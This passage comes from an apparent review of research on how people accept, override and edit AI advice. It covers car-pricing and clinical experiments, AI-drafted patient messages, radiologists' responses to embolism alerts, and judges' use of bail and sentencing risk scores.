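People who answered first did see their own choice in the comparison, and it could be right. But the explanation then gave reasons against it, which Buçinca and colleagues think may have cancelled out the benefit of thinking first. These participants also felt less competent and less free to choose than those who saw the comparison from the start, and having their answers repeatedly corrected did not make them more accurate.

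### Splitting the advice by source

Some AI systems combine several kinds of information, such as a scan and blood tests, into one suggestion. Showing a separate conclusion for each source might help, because a conflict between them could warn the user that the suggestion is unreliable. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested this with 240 people who judged whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. GPT-5.1 gave a verdict based on the photographs and specifications together, which was right for 75% of the cars. Half the participants also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and the specifications alone. Half of each group received written explanations.

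| | Accepted right advice | Overrode wrong advice | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 69.8% | 41.9% | 111.7% |
| Split by source | 74.7% | 35.8% | 110.5% |
| Without explanations | 69.9% | 40.0% | 109.9% |
| With explanations | 74.6% | 37.7% | 112.3% |

Splitting the advice made people accept more of it, right or wrong, and they overrode wrong advice significantly less often. The sum of the rates of accepting right advice and overriding wrong advice hardly changed, so people became no better at telling right advice from wrong. Overall accuracy rose by about two points, which was not significant.

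Explanations raised overall accuracy by about three points, which was significant on the planned one-sided test. Accuracy rose because people accepted more of the right advice, while they overrode wrong advice about as often as without explanations. Explanations did better than splitting the advice, but they did not demonstrably improve people's judgement either. Even people who had both split advice and explanations were right only 67% of the time, and would have reached 75% by accepting everything.

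Showing the separate verdicts changed people's decisions only when the verdicts agreed. In those cases, people accepted right advice more often (80%, up from 71%) but overrode wrong advice less often (25%, down from 38%). They apparently treated agreement as confirmation, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether or not the verdicts agreed. Both verdicts also came from the same model, so both could contain the same mistake.

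In a real system, conflict between sources may well indicate an error, and would then be worth pointing out. The researchers suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, and telling people what a conflict implies about reliability. They have not tested either change.

### Adapting the display to the user

A fixed interface shows everyone the same display, however often they accept the AI's suggestions. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) instead changed the display according to how much each person currently trusted the AI. Laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed written cases, with 30 problems per session. For each problem, they gave an answer, saw the AI's suggestion and confidence, gave a final answer, learned the correct answer, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

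These trust ratings predicted whether doctors would accept or reject the AI's diagnoses. When doctors initially disagreed with the AI, they went on to accept 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses if their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

When trust was below 5, the adaptive interface added an explanation supporting the suggestion. When it was above 8, the interface added a counter-explanation, giving reasons the suggestion might be wrong. A counter-explanation for a diagnosis of bronchitis, for instance, would mention another possible cause of the symptoms. This approach uses part of Miller's evaluative AI but keeps the recommendation.

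When trust was low, the supporting explanations reduced underreliance by 13% to 31%, depending on the task. When trust was high, the counter-explanations reduced overreliance by 10% to 23%. Showing either kind every time worked less well and sometimes lowered accuracy. The researchers suspect that people who saw supporting explanations for many wrong suggestions stopped believing them.

Most of these tests used a simulated AI, but the approach also worked with a small language model, Llama 3.1. Underreliance at low trust fell from 65% to 44%, and overreliance at high trust from 56% to 42%.

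Srinivasan and Thomason also tested pauses on the science questions. Making people wait ten seconds before their final answer reduced inappropriate reliance when trust was high. When trust was low, the researchers tried a ten-second message saying the AI was thinking, but it didn't help. The message was untrue, since the AI did no extra work during the delay.

People who saw a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before answering, so some of the benefit may come from the pause. The groups were also small, with 30 laypeople or 20 doctors in each. The researchers assigned people to designs at random, but the explanations could affect later trust, so the low-trust moments in one group may involve different people or harder cases than those in the other.

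The method also depends on people rating their trust after every case, which few doctors would tolerate. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways to infer trust from the record of the session. None scored above 0.5 at detecting high or low trust, on a scale where 1 means finding every such moment with no false alarms. High trust can also be justified. If an AI is right 99% of the time, nearly every counter-explanation will be an argument against a right answer.

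*Who Should I Trust* (2023) avoids that last problem by adapting to accuracy instead of trust. The software estimates how likely the person and the AI each are to be right about the current case, then either displays the estimates or uses them to change the workflow or the AI's recommendation. The researchers report that this reduced excessive trust in the AI without causing too little trust, and improved joint performance. This approach comes closer to what Guo and colleagues' ideal decision-maker would do, but it needs a good estimate of how often this person is right about this kind of case, which a hospital would have trouble getting for rare conditions.

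### Time and lasting effects

Waiting 30 seconds on each of 100 alerts would take a radiologist 50 minutes. Because of such delays, and because users dislike forcing, Buçinca and colleagues suggested in 2021 that designers use it only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision. Adding ten-second pauses only when users' trust is high partly does this.

People can also be less hurried in experiments than in practice. Everyone in the used-car study had to look at each listing for at least 20 seconds before moving on, so the study provides little evidence about people who can accept a suggestion after a glance.

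None of these experiments tested an interface over months. The meal study took 15 minutes on average and the car study about 17. In a job, people might learn to get around the interface, for example by entering any answer when they have to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, or by checking their email when they have to wait. The benefits might also grow if contrastive explanations keep improving people's own judgement and help them catch errors they would now miss, but Buçinca and colleagues measured learning only at the end of a single session. Researchers could test these possibilities by randomly assigning doctors to different interfaces for several months and tracking how many wrong suggestions they catch and how many right ones they reject.

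## Modifying AI output: studies of editing

People who edit an AI suggestion judge it part by part rather than accepting or rejecting it as a whole, so they may handle some parts well and others badly. Editing also draws their attention to what the AI wrote and away from what it left out.

Suppose a patient taking blood thinners for a pulmonary embolism asks whether she can fly next week. The AI's draft reply recommends walking around during the flight, drinking water and continuing the tablets. Her doctor shortens the first sentence, corrects the name of the drug and sends it. The reply is now accurate, but it doesn't tell her to get urgent help if she becomes breathless again. Because the draft left this out, the doctor had no suggestion to accept, change or reject, and would have had to think of it unprompted.

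### Measuring a change to a number

Modification is easiest to measure when the suggestion is a number. The weight of advice shows how far someone moves from their own first answer toward the AI's:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

If someone first estimates 100, the AI advises 140 and the final answer is 110, the weight is 10/40, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means they ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The formula is undefined if the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is then zero.

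The best weight depends on how accurate the two sides are. If their errors are independent and neither side tends to guess too high or too low, it is

best weight = (person's typical error)² / [(person's typical error)² + (AI's typical error)²]

If a person is typically off by 20 and an AI by 10, the best weight to give the AI's estimate is 20²/(20² + 10²), or 0.8. That weight gives a typical error of about 9, which is smaller than either makes alone. A weight of 0.25 gives a typical error of about 15.

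A doctor who starts from an AI draft doesn't first give an answer without it, so researchers can't calculate a weight of advice. They often use edit distance instead, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions between the draft and the final text. Edit distance is a poor measure of how much an edit matters. Inserting "not" is a tiny edit that can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and an edit distance of zero could mean either that the draft was complete or that the doctor overlooked a gap.

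### Adjustable forecasts

The option to modify a suggestion also affects whether people use the AI at all. In the original experiments on algorithm aversion, people had to use a model's forecasts for every case or for none. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested what happens when people can adjust the forecasts. Participants predicted how high school students had ranked on a maths test, from 0 to 100, and earned more for accurate predictions. They knew the model was off by 17.5 points on average. The table shows how many chose to use it in two experiments, with 288 and 816 participants.

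| Changes allowed | Chose the model, first experiment | Chose the model, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Up to 2 points per forecast | – | 68% |
| Up to 5 points per forecast | – | 71% |
| Up to 10 points per forecast | 76% | 71% |
| Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | – |

An adjustment of 2 points can't do much to correct an error of 17.5, so people seem to have wanted some control more than the power to fix mistakes. Those allowed to adjust the forecasts by up to 10 points changed them by only 5 on average. The preference for control also extends to forecasts made by people. In a further experiment, the option to adjust by up to 5 points raised the share choosing an algorithm from 46% to 69%, and the share choosing another participant's forecasts from 21% to 41%.

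People who could adjust the model made smaller errors, but only because more of them used it. A third experiment, with 818 people, looked at the adjustments themselves. In the first round, people randomly assigned to adjust the forecasts freely did worse than those who had to use them unchanged. People limited to 10 points did about as well as those who made no changes. In the second round, people could choose a method:

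| Method chosen in the second round | Average error |
|---|---|
| Model, adjusted by up to 10 points | 17.9 |
| Model, unchanged | 18.2 |
| Model, adjusted freely | 20.3 |
| Own forecasts only | 24.5 |

The difference between the first two rows could easily be due to chance, so the experiment offers no evidence of synergy.

Participants had the same nine facts about each student as the model, so they had little basis for improving its forecasts. A doctor editing a draft often knows things that the AI doesn't, such as how a patient lives or what the local hospital does. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that tight limits may not help in such cases.

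### Writing, editing and instructing

*Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of answering patients. Nine ophthalmologists in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one doctor wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a draft by GPT-4o, and a third could change the draft only by giving the AI instructions such as "remove the first sentence". Other doctors in the study then rated the answers without knowing how their colleagues had produced them.

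| | Writing | Editing | Instructing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 52 s | 28 s | 46 s |
| Average length | 90 characters | 335 characters | 352 characters |
| Drafts that the doctor changed | – | 24% | 35% |
| Average time when the doctor changed the draft | – | 50 s | 85 s |
| Harmful ratings | 14 | 7 | 5 |

The raters found both kinds of AI-assisted answer more accurate, more complete and less harmful than the answers written from scratch. But nobody rated the AI's original drafts for comparison, so the study can't show whether the doctors improved them. Doctors in the editing condition left three quarters of the drafts unchanged, so most of the advantage probably came from the AI's text.

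The time savings came from those unchanged drafts too. The averages imply that doctors spent about 21 seconds reading and approving a draft they didn't edit. Changing a draft took about as long as writing an answer, and changing it by instructing the AI took much longer. By the same arithmetic, instructing the AI would save time over writing only if fewer than about 45% of drafts needed changes. This figure is rough because the drafts that doctors changed may have answered harder questions.

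Doctors sometimes left in advice they disagreed with. One doctor would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair in the bath, but left in the draft's advice of one week because it was "not completely wrong". This may be automation bias, though surgeons differ on such details and the draft's advice may have been as good as the doctor's. Other errors were clearer. The AI answered that surgeons do not put a needle in the eye, and one doctor corrected this to say that some steps do use needles.

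Asking the AI to make edits introduced new errors. In one case, a doctor asked it to remove the third sentence and it removed the second. The interface showed additions in green and deletions in red strikethrough, which helped doctors notice such errors.

Studies of live systems give less reason to expect AI drafts to speed up replies. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study by Tai-Seale and colleagues of 10,679 replies to patients. Doctors with access to GPT-4 drafts spent longer reading, took as long as before to reply, and sent longer messages. They tended to keep the pleasantries and edit the substance. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports on an analysis of 146,000 conversations, which concluded that editing a draft may take longer than writing the reply from scratch. Many drafts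 also go unused. According to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of the drafts.

### When editing doesn't improve the draft

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), a Google study, compared documents before and after doctors edited them. An AI system, g-AMIE, interviewed actors playing patients in 60 scenarios but was not allowed to give them medical advice. It drafted a message to the patient and a note with a diagnosis and treatment plan. An experienced doctor then edited both and decided whether to send the message. For comparison, a group of early-career doctors and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the same job as g-AMIE. The overseeing doctors didn't know who or what had written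 each draft.

The doctors overseeing g-AMIE often edited its diagnoses and treatment plans. In half the cases, they saw a clinically significant reason to change the plan. Yet when independent doctors rated the edited and unedited versions, their ratings showed no significant improvement in the diagnoses or plans. The edits improved the diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13.

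The condition for synergy helps explain this, because a good draft has fewer errors to correct and more right answers that editing could make wrong. By an automated rating, g-AMIE's leading diagnosis was right in 82% of cases, compared with 53% for the early-career doctors. Edits improved the early-career doctors' diagnoses in 12 cases. Editing can help a great deal when drafts are poor. *For the record*, a review of AI tools that turn consultations into notes, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people reviewed notes made by speech recognition.

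The ratings may also have missed some benefits of editing. The overseeing doctors consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had invented. Many of their other edits shortened its long notes, for example by cutting the reasons for a diagnosis. Shorter notes could help a busy reader without improving the diagnosis. Vedadi and colleagues suspect that editors and raters had different readers in mind, and that rating scales designed for human-written notes may not suit AI-written notes.

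### What drafts leave out

When doctors choose which AI drafts to use, they may filter out obvious mistakes better than subtle ones. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, looked for errors in 1,570 drafts from Stanford's health system. The 132 drafts that doctors used averaged 0.27 errors each, compared with 0.69 for the discarded ones. Used drafts were less likely to leave part of the patient's question unanswered, or to contain another patient's data or the wrong name. But they were slightly more likely to miss a need for more urgent care (by 1.1 percentage points) or to omit advice on when to seek help (by 0.4 points).

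This fits the idea that omissions go unnoticed, but the evidence is weak. Among 132 drafts, 1.1 percentage points is one or two messages. An AI judge labelled the errors, and its labels exactly matched a physician's for only 50 of 100 messages. It also judged the unedited drafts, so a doctor could have added the missing advice before sending the reply.

An audit of 50 AI drafts of emergency department notes found six omissions and one invention, according to *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*. The invention was a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors removed it, and the one who didn't was the least experienced. To judge how serious the omissions were, the researchers checked notes the doctors had written by hand about the same patients. Those notes left out the same items 58% of the time, which suggests most of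 the items were minor. The check doesn't show how often the doctors restored the missing items when editing the AI drafts.

In a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, primary care doctors also overlooked errors that the researchers had planted in draft replies. Sharma and colleagues cite the experiment among other work on overreliance.

A draft with gaps can still lead to a more complete reply than the doctor would have written alone. Suppose a good reply needs ten points and the draft has eight. If doctors add each missing point a quarter of the time, their replies will average 8.5 points, which is better than a doctor who would have remembered seven alone. The higher completeness ratings in the cataract study are consistent with this. But one missing point can matter more than all the others, and editing may make people less likely to look for it. One ophthalmologist who wrote from scratch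 kept wondering, "Am I forgetting something?", whereas doctors said that when editing, they searched long drafts for things to change.

People may be better at filling gaps when they know the facts independently. In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared 62,811 sections of AI-drafted consultation notes with the versions clinicians signed. The clinicians, who had been at the consultations, dropped 216,199 sentences, reworded 52,542 and inserted 165,939. The last figure overstates how much they added, because the software counted a heavily rewritten sentence as one dropped and one inserted.

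Some of the clinicians' additions expressed doubt. In the text they reworded, they added cautious terms to 4,803 sections that had none and removed all such terms from 3,135. The most common substitution replaced "likely" with "possibly". A draft that sounds too certain is also incomplete, because it omits doubt that a clinician who remembers being unsure can restore.

A reader without that knowledge may be unable to repair the text. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* quotes an online discussion started by a rehabilitation clinician who had received a well-written AI summary from another hospital. The summary listed the patient's drugs but didn't explain why doctors had chosen an anticonvulsant dose or record whether the patient had had a seizure. The clinician could see that the reasons were missing but would have had to recover them from the original records.

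### Which suggested sentences stay

When an AI completes text as people type, they decide sentence by sentence whether to accept, modify or reject its suggestions. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written about whether social media is good for society. An assistant based on GPT-3, which the researchers had set up to argue for one side, suggested text whenever the writers paused. During the interview, each writer watched a replay of the session and explained their decisions.

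Most writers kept a suggested sentence if they broadly agreed with it, and some kept anything that didn't contradict their argument. Good prose also persuaded writers to accept suggestions, partly because they took it as a sign of expertise. Judging a finished sentence was easier than composing one, and several writers treated the suggestion as a default that they could change later. Writers rejected sentences that they disagreed with, that didn't sound like them or that described experiences they hadn't had. After agreeing with the first few suggestions, one writer started to accept them without reading to the end.

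Writers usually kept the main idea of a suggestion when they edited it. One deleted "overall" from the claim that social media is, overall, good for society, because they weren't sure that its benefits outweighed its harms. Others swapped "however" for "but", or added an example from their own lives. Even rejected suggestions had an effect, because some writers went on to argue against them.

The researchers also analysed records of 1,291 writing sessions from an earlier experiment. People using the AI assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7% sooner, probably because they spent time reading suggestions. When writers saw a suggestion on a topic, their odds of writing about it were about four times as high. Some of this association may exist because the assistant continued whatever the writer had started. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is stronger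 evidence that the assistant influenced what people wrote. Writers with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, while those with the positive one wrote more about global connections.

Both groups covered a narrower range of topics than people without AI. This kind of omission is harder to see than a missing safety warning, because a writer can check and agree with every suggested sentence without noticing the missing arguments. Most interviewees felt in full control because they could change anything on the screen. Such assistants can also shift writers' own opinions.

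These effects would probably be weaker with an assistant that didn't favor one side. But a current model would write better than GPT-3, so writers might accept more of its sentences.

### Making omissions visible

Highlighting changes, as the cataract interface did, helps people check an edit but can't reveal what both the AI and the editor left out. To catch omissions, people need something to compare the draft with. The interface could list each of the patient's questions beside the sentence that answers it, and mark facts from the medical record that the draft doesn't use. It could also include fixed headings, such as "when to get urgent help". In the reply about flying, that heading would have been empty, so the doctor could have seen that the advice was missing.

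Showing doctors the source material may not be enough to help them catch errors. Google's interface displayed the full patient interview beside the note, so a doctor could check the note against it. In one case, g-AMIE did not account for a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A doctor could catch this by rereading the interview, but that would add effort to the already demanding task of reviewing g-AMIE's long notes. Marking the unused symptom would make the check much quicker.

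Software that finds gaps will also make mistakes. Chen and colleagues built a checker that compares each draft with up to five similar messages and the replies that clinicians sent. It found errors in 36 of 100 drafts, while a physician found them in 57. A doctor who assumed that nothing was missing because no warning appeared would be showing automation bias. A more sensitive checker would raise more false alarms, as Park and colleagues found when they told AI models to look specifically for missing steps.

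Doctors also leave things out on purpose. The ophthalmologists deleted text more often than they added it because they thought patients wanted short answers. A checker that flagged every deleted sentence would soon annoy them, so the interface should let them dismiss a point once and save that choice. Alternatively, the interface could ask doctors to note the essential points before it shows the draft, which would prompt them again to consider what they might be forgetting. But this would take up some of the time the draft was meant to save, and the evidence is mixed on whether answering before seeing a suggestion helps.

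Bhat and colleagues recommend showing suggestions at the cursor when the writer's direction is clear, and in a sidebar when they might change the topic or argument. They also suggest offering several alternatives instead of one polished sentence. If the alternatives included opposing arguments, the writer could see some of what a single suggestion leaves out. None of these studies randomly assigned editors to an interface that marks omissions, so it is unknown whether one would lead them to fill more of the important gaps.

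## Records of accepted and overridden advice in hospitals and courts

Hospital and court records show how people treat an AI's suggestions about real patients and defendants after years of use. The people deciding are busy, have formed habits and may have to answer for their mistakes.

A hospital usually switches an AI on for everyone at a site, so there is no randomly chosen group without it, and other changes at the time may explain the results. As with edited message drafts, the records don't show what people would have done without the suggestion, and often nobody learns the right answer.

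### Five years of embolism alerts

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues collected 117,063 scans for suspected pulmonary embolism, signed by 389 radiologists at eight hospital sites between 2012 and 2024. The sites introduced the AI at different times from August 2019 to July 2022. For the 53,880 scans with an AI prediction on record, the decisions divide as follows:

| | Radiologist reports a clot | Radiologist reports no clot |
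|---|---|---|
| **AI flags a clot** | 8.9% | 1.7% |
| **AI flags nothing** | 1.6% | 87.8% |

The average radiologist agreed with 84% of the AI's positive flags and 97% of its negatives. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues infer that radiologists accept negatives more readily, but the gap could arise even if radiologists ignored the AI, because most scans are clear and so most negatives are right. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a clot, and the AI flags 88 of them and 18 of the other 900. A radiologist who never looked at the AI and made no mistakes would agree with 83% of its positives (88 of 106) and 99% of its negatives (882 of 894).

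Radiologists rejected about 30% of positive flags in the first year and about 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. They disagreed with only 2–3% of negatives throughout.

Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive flags and others almost none, even after five years. Women rejected 11.6% on average and men 18.0%, while years of experience made no clear difference. Some of this spread is probably noise, because a radiologist who saw a single flag can only have a rejection rate of 0% or 100%. The quarter of radiologists who read the fewest scans read a median of seven each, and the AI flagged only about one scan in nine.

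The software also logged whether radiologists moved the mouse over the key image in an alert before signing their report. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues divided them into four groups by how often they did this:

| Average share of alerts hovered over | Positive flags accepted |
|---|---|
| 8% | 81% |
| 18% | 88% |
| 26% | 91% |
| 45% | 81% |

They suggest that the first group bypassed the alerts and relied on their own reading, while the last group examined the alerts closely and found reasons to reject some. This is plausible, but radiologists may instead have examined alerts closely because they already doubted them. The typical radiologist received nearly all alerts after opening the scan, and so may have begun to form a view before seeing them.

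Follow-up scans give limited evidence of whether the radiologist or the AI was right when they disagreed. Of 35,896 patients scanned while the AI was in use, 1,375 had another scan within 30 days. When the radiologist had reported a clot that the AI had not flagged, the radiologist and the AI both found no clot on 54% of the second scans. When the radiologist had rejected an AI flag, both found no clot on 65% of the second scans and both found one on 31%.

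That 31% may include clots the radiologists had missed, but the groups were small. The reported percentages fit 48 patients in the first group and 26 in the second. A second scan is also a poor test of the first, because treatment can dissolve a real clot and a new one can form. Even when the radiologist and the AI had both found a clot on the first scan, they both found one on the second in only 36% of cases.

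### Learning or automation bias

The fall in rejections could reflect learning from patients' outcomes or growing automation bias. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues add that hospitals may encourage agreement with the AI to reduce missed diagnoses and liability.

The same rejection rate can reflect different amounts of overreliance. Suppose 85 of every 100 AI flags for clots are right, and radiologists at first reject 30 flags, consisting of the 15 false alarms and 15 real clots. Later they reject only 12. If all 12 are false alarms, radiologists no longer reject any real clots and accept only three false alarms, which is a great improvement. If six are false alarms and six are real clots, they reject nine fewer real clots than before but also accept nine false alarms, which suggests some overreliance.

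Other figures in the study don't settle the question:

- **Diagnoses:** If nothing else had changed, a fall in rejections from 30% to 12% would have raised the share of scans with a reported clot by about two percentage points. That share was 10.1% before the AI and 10.3% with it. Something else must have offset the fall, such as a change in the patients or in the accuracy of the flags.
- **Time of day:** If tired radiologists deferred more, they should have rejected fewer flags at night. They rejected 15.4% at night and 18.5% during the day, a difference that could be due to chance.
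- **Speed:** The time from ordering a scan to the diagnosis stayed at about 3.6 hours. Most of that may be waiting, so it says little about how carefully anyone read the scan.
- **Deaths:** Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe mortality as roughly unchanged, but deaths within 30 days rose from 4.3% to 5.1% of patients, more than chance would explain. The AI need not be the cause. The later period includes the Covid pandemic, and emergency departments ordered 75% of its scans, up from 56%.

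Staff turnover is another possible explanation. The average radiologist appears in the AI period for months totaling only 1.7 years, so different people made many of the early and late decisions.

Radiologists may also not learn equally well from both kinds of error. They may hear about it if they reject a flag and the patient gets worse. But if they accept a false alarm, the patient takes blood thinners and recovers from whatever was really wrong, and the mistake may never be noticed. Such feedback would teach radiologists to accept more flags even if many were false.

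*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) proposes a trial to measure the effect of habit. The trial would randomly assign people to start using an AI at different times, then compare experienced and first-time users on the same date. If the experienced users make better decisions, they have learned something useful, whereas automation bias is a likely reason if they do worse. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice, of which only 51 dealt with repeated exposure. A trial of embolism alerts would also need independent experts to establish which flags were right.

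### Why missing outcomes make overrides hard to score

In courts, a decision can prevent anyone from learning whether it was right. A judge who releases a defendant before trial will find out whether the defendant misses a court date or is arrested again. If the judge detains the defendant, nobody can observe what the defendant would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

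Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 100 people, and a judge releases 80 and detains 20. If 12 of the 80 get into trouble, their misconduct rate is 15%. That rate may not apply to the other 20, because the judge may have detained them based on information the algorithm didn't have, such as a threat to a witness. In that case far more of them might have got into trouble if released, so it would be a mistake to apply the 15% rate and conclude that the judge detained 17 of them needlessly.

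*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that avoids part of this problem by randomising which cases come with advice. The judge saw a risk assessment in about half of the 1,891 cases. The judge then either demanded cash bail or released the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit.

Let G be the share of people who would behave well if released without bail, and R the share whom the judge releases in this way and who do behave well. The share from whom the judge demands bail needlessly is G − R. Nobody knows G, but randomisation makes it the same on average with and without the advice, so it cancels out:

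change in needless bail = (G − R with advice) − (G − R without advice) = R without advice − R with advice

Suppose that without advice a judge releases 70 people in 100, of whom 56 behave well. With advice the judge releases 72, of whom 60 behave well. Four fewer people in 100 are given bail needlessly, and releases that end in misconduct fall from 14 to 12. The judge therefore makes six fewer errors per 100 cases, although the total number of errors is still unknown.

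In the real trial, the advice did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. The judge made the same choice as the algorithm in 70% of cases without seeing its recommendation and in 75.5% of cases after seeing it. Most of the agreement would have happened without the advice, so the second figure alone could make the judge seem more reliant on the algorithm than they were.

Following every recommendation would have led to more errors than the judge made in predicting missed court dates and new violent crimes. The algorithm also tended to recommend bail for more people who would have behaved well if released.

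### The judges who beat the algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) reached a less favorable conclusion about judges in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, which studied 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges overrode 18% of recommendations overall, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain.

Some overrides reflect a judge's general leniency, which doesn't show whether the judge is good at predicting misconduct. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how many defendants would have committed misconduct if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

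Answering this required estimating how often low-scoring defendants whom judges had detained would have committed misconduct if released. The court assigned judges to cases almost at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. Suppose judges who released 80% of a low-risk group saw 14% misconduct among those released, and judges who released 90% saw 15%. Extending that trend gives about 16% if everyone in the group were released.

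Using the extrapolation, Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Without it, assuming first the best and then the worst about every detained defendant would have given a range of 0% to 98%. Misconduct was on average 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm, and nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random.

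The other 10%, or about six judges, outperformed the algorithm. They had similar demographics, politics and experience to their colleagues, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on the information it used. The difference seems to lie in how the judges used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the more accurate group put more weight than the less accurate group on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less on demographic factors such as race.

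The less accurate judges also overreacted to unrelated cases. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows that after these judges heard a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, their release rate for other defendants fell by up to about 12 percentage points. The more accurate judges showed no such drop.

Angelova and colleagues estimated the share of judges who beat the algorithm, but their figures for individual judges were generally too imprecise to identify which ones did. The results therefore don't show that a court could pick out the six best judges and make the others follow the algorithm. The estimates also assume that the trend across judges holds for people whom even lenient judges detained.

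The Dane County trial and this study tested different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether algorithms beat judges. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the algorithm's recommendations as given, including how strict they were. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the cutoff to match each judge's release rate, so they tested only how well the algorithm ranked people. An algorithm can rank defendants well and still recommend bail for too many of them. The two places also used different algorithms, and results from one judge in Wisconsin may not apply elsewhere.

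### Overrides that serve another goal

A judge's override can be a mistake under the algorithm's criteria without being one under the judge's own. In 2002, courts across Virginia began using a risk score in sentencing for drug, theft and fraud offences. It recommended alternatives to incarceration, such as probation, for the lowest-risk offenders. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that fewer than half of the offenders recommended for an alternative received one.

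The score influenced judges. Offenders who just qualified for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who just missed it. But Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the scheme reduced reoffending, and judges seemed to use it less over time.

Age explains part of this. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so the algorithm gave them higher scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. If judges had followed every recommendation, the chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points for young defendants relative to older ones, but it rose by only 4. A judge who thinks a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old may accept the algorithm's prediction and still reject its recommendation. This problem is smaller in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, where judges could legally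 consider only the risk of misconduct before trial.

Judges may also lack a practical way to follow the advice. According to *Judging Risk*, 42% of low-risk offenders in Virginia received an alternative sentence in 2016, and the rate varied widely between judges. In a survey, most judges reported that their area lacked adequate alternatives to prison. Others, including one who commented, "I also don't go to psychics," had no interest in the scores.

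Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review this research in *Man and Machine* and conclude that risk scores have had modest effects at most. They also see no sign that judges rely on the scores too much. The first conclusion fits the Wisconsin and Virginia results. The second is less certain, because a judge who overrides many recommendations can still accept wrong ones. Judges in Virginia apparently lost interest in the scores, whereas the radiologists increasingly agreed with the AI, so repeated use does not always lead people to defer more.

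### Screeners who overrode wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created something close to a natural experiment on wrong advice. Workers at a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, they saw a risk score from 1 to 20, based on records such as a family's past contact with social services. In some cases, the software failed to retrieve these records correctly, so it displayed the wrong score.

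De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores that the workers should have seen. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the first group and about 15% of the second, which suggests that the workers had chosen well. But nobody visited the families whose cases the workers turned away, so these figures, like the bail data, are missing outcomes for some cases.

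Workers were less consistent when the displayed score was too high, investigating fewer of these cases only in the highest range of scores. For the riskiest cases, the software displayed a "mandatory" label, and workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. But they investigated only 66% of all cases with this label, and 57% of those that had received it by mistake.

The workers may not have noticed that any score was wrong. Someone who looked only at the call and the family's records would also have investigated more of the cases with scores that were too low. But the workers did not ignore the score altogether. With the tool, they investigated 71% of the cases that deserved the "mandatory" label, up from 58% before it, so they seem to have used the score alongside their own judgement.

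De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the workers could still look up the correct information in the original records and had learned the job without a score. New workers who have always had a score may be less able to catch such errors.

### What each system displayed

These systems gave users very different amounts of explanation:

| System | What the user saw |
|---|---|
| Embolism software | An alert with the key slice and a heat map if positive, and a grey indicator if negative |
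| Dane County bail | Three risk scores and a recommendation |
| Mid-Atlantic bail | Two risk scores, a recommendation and the risk factors behind them |
| Virginia sentencing | A ticked box if the offender was low-risk, with the score on later pages |
| Allegheny child welfare | A score, with a "mandatory" label for the riskiest cases |

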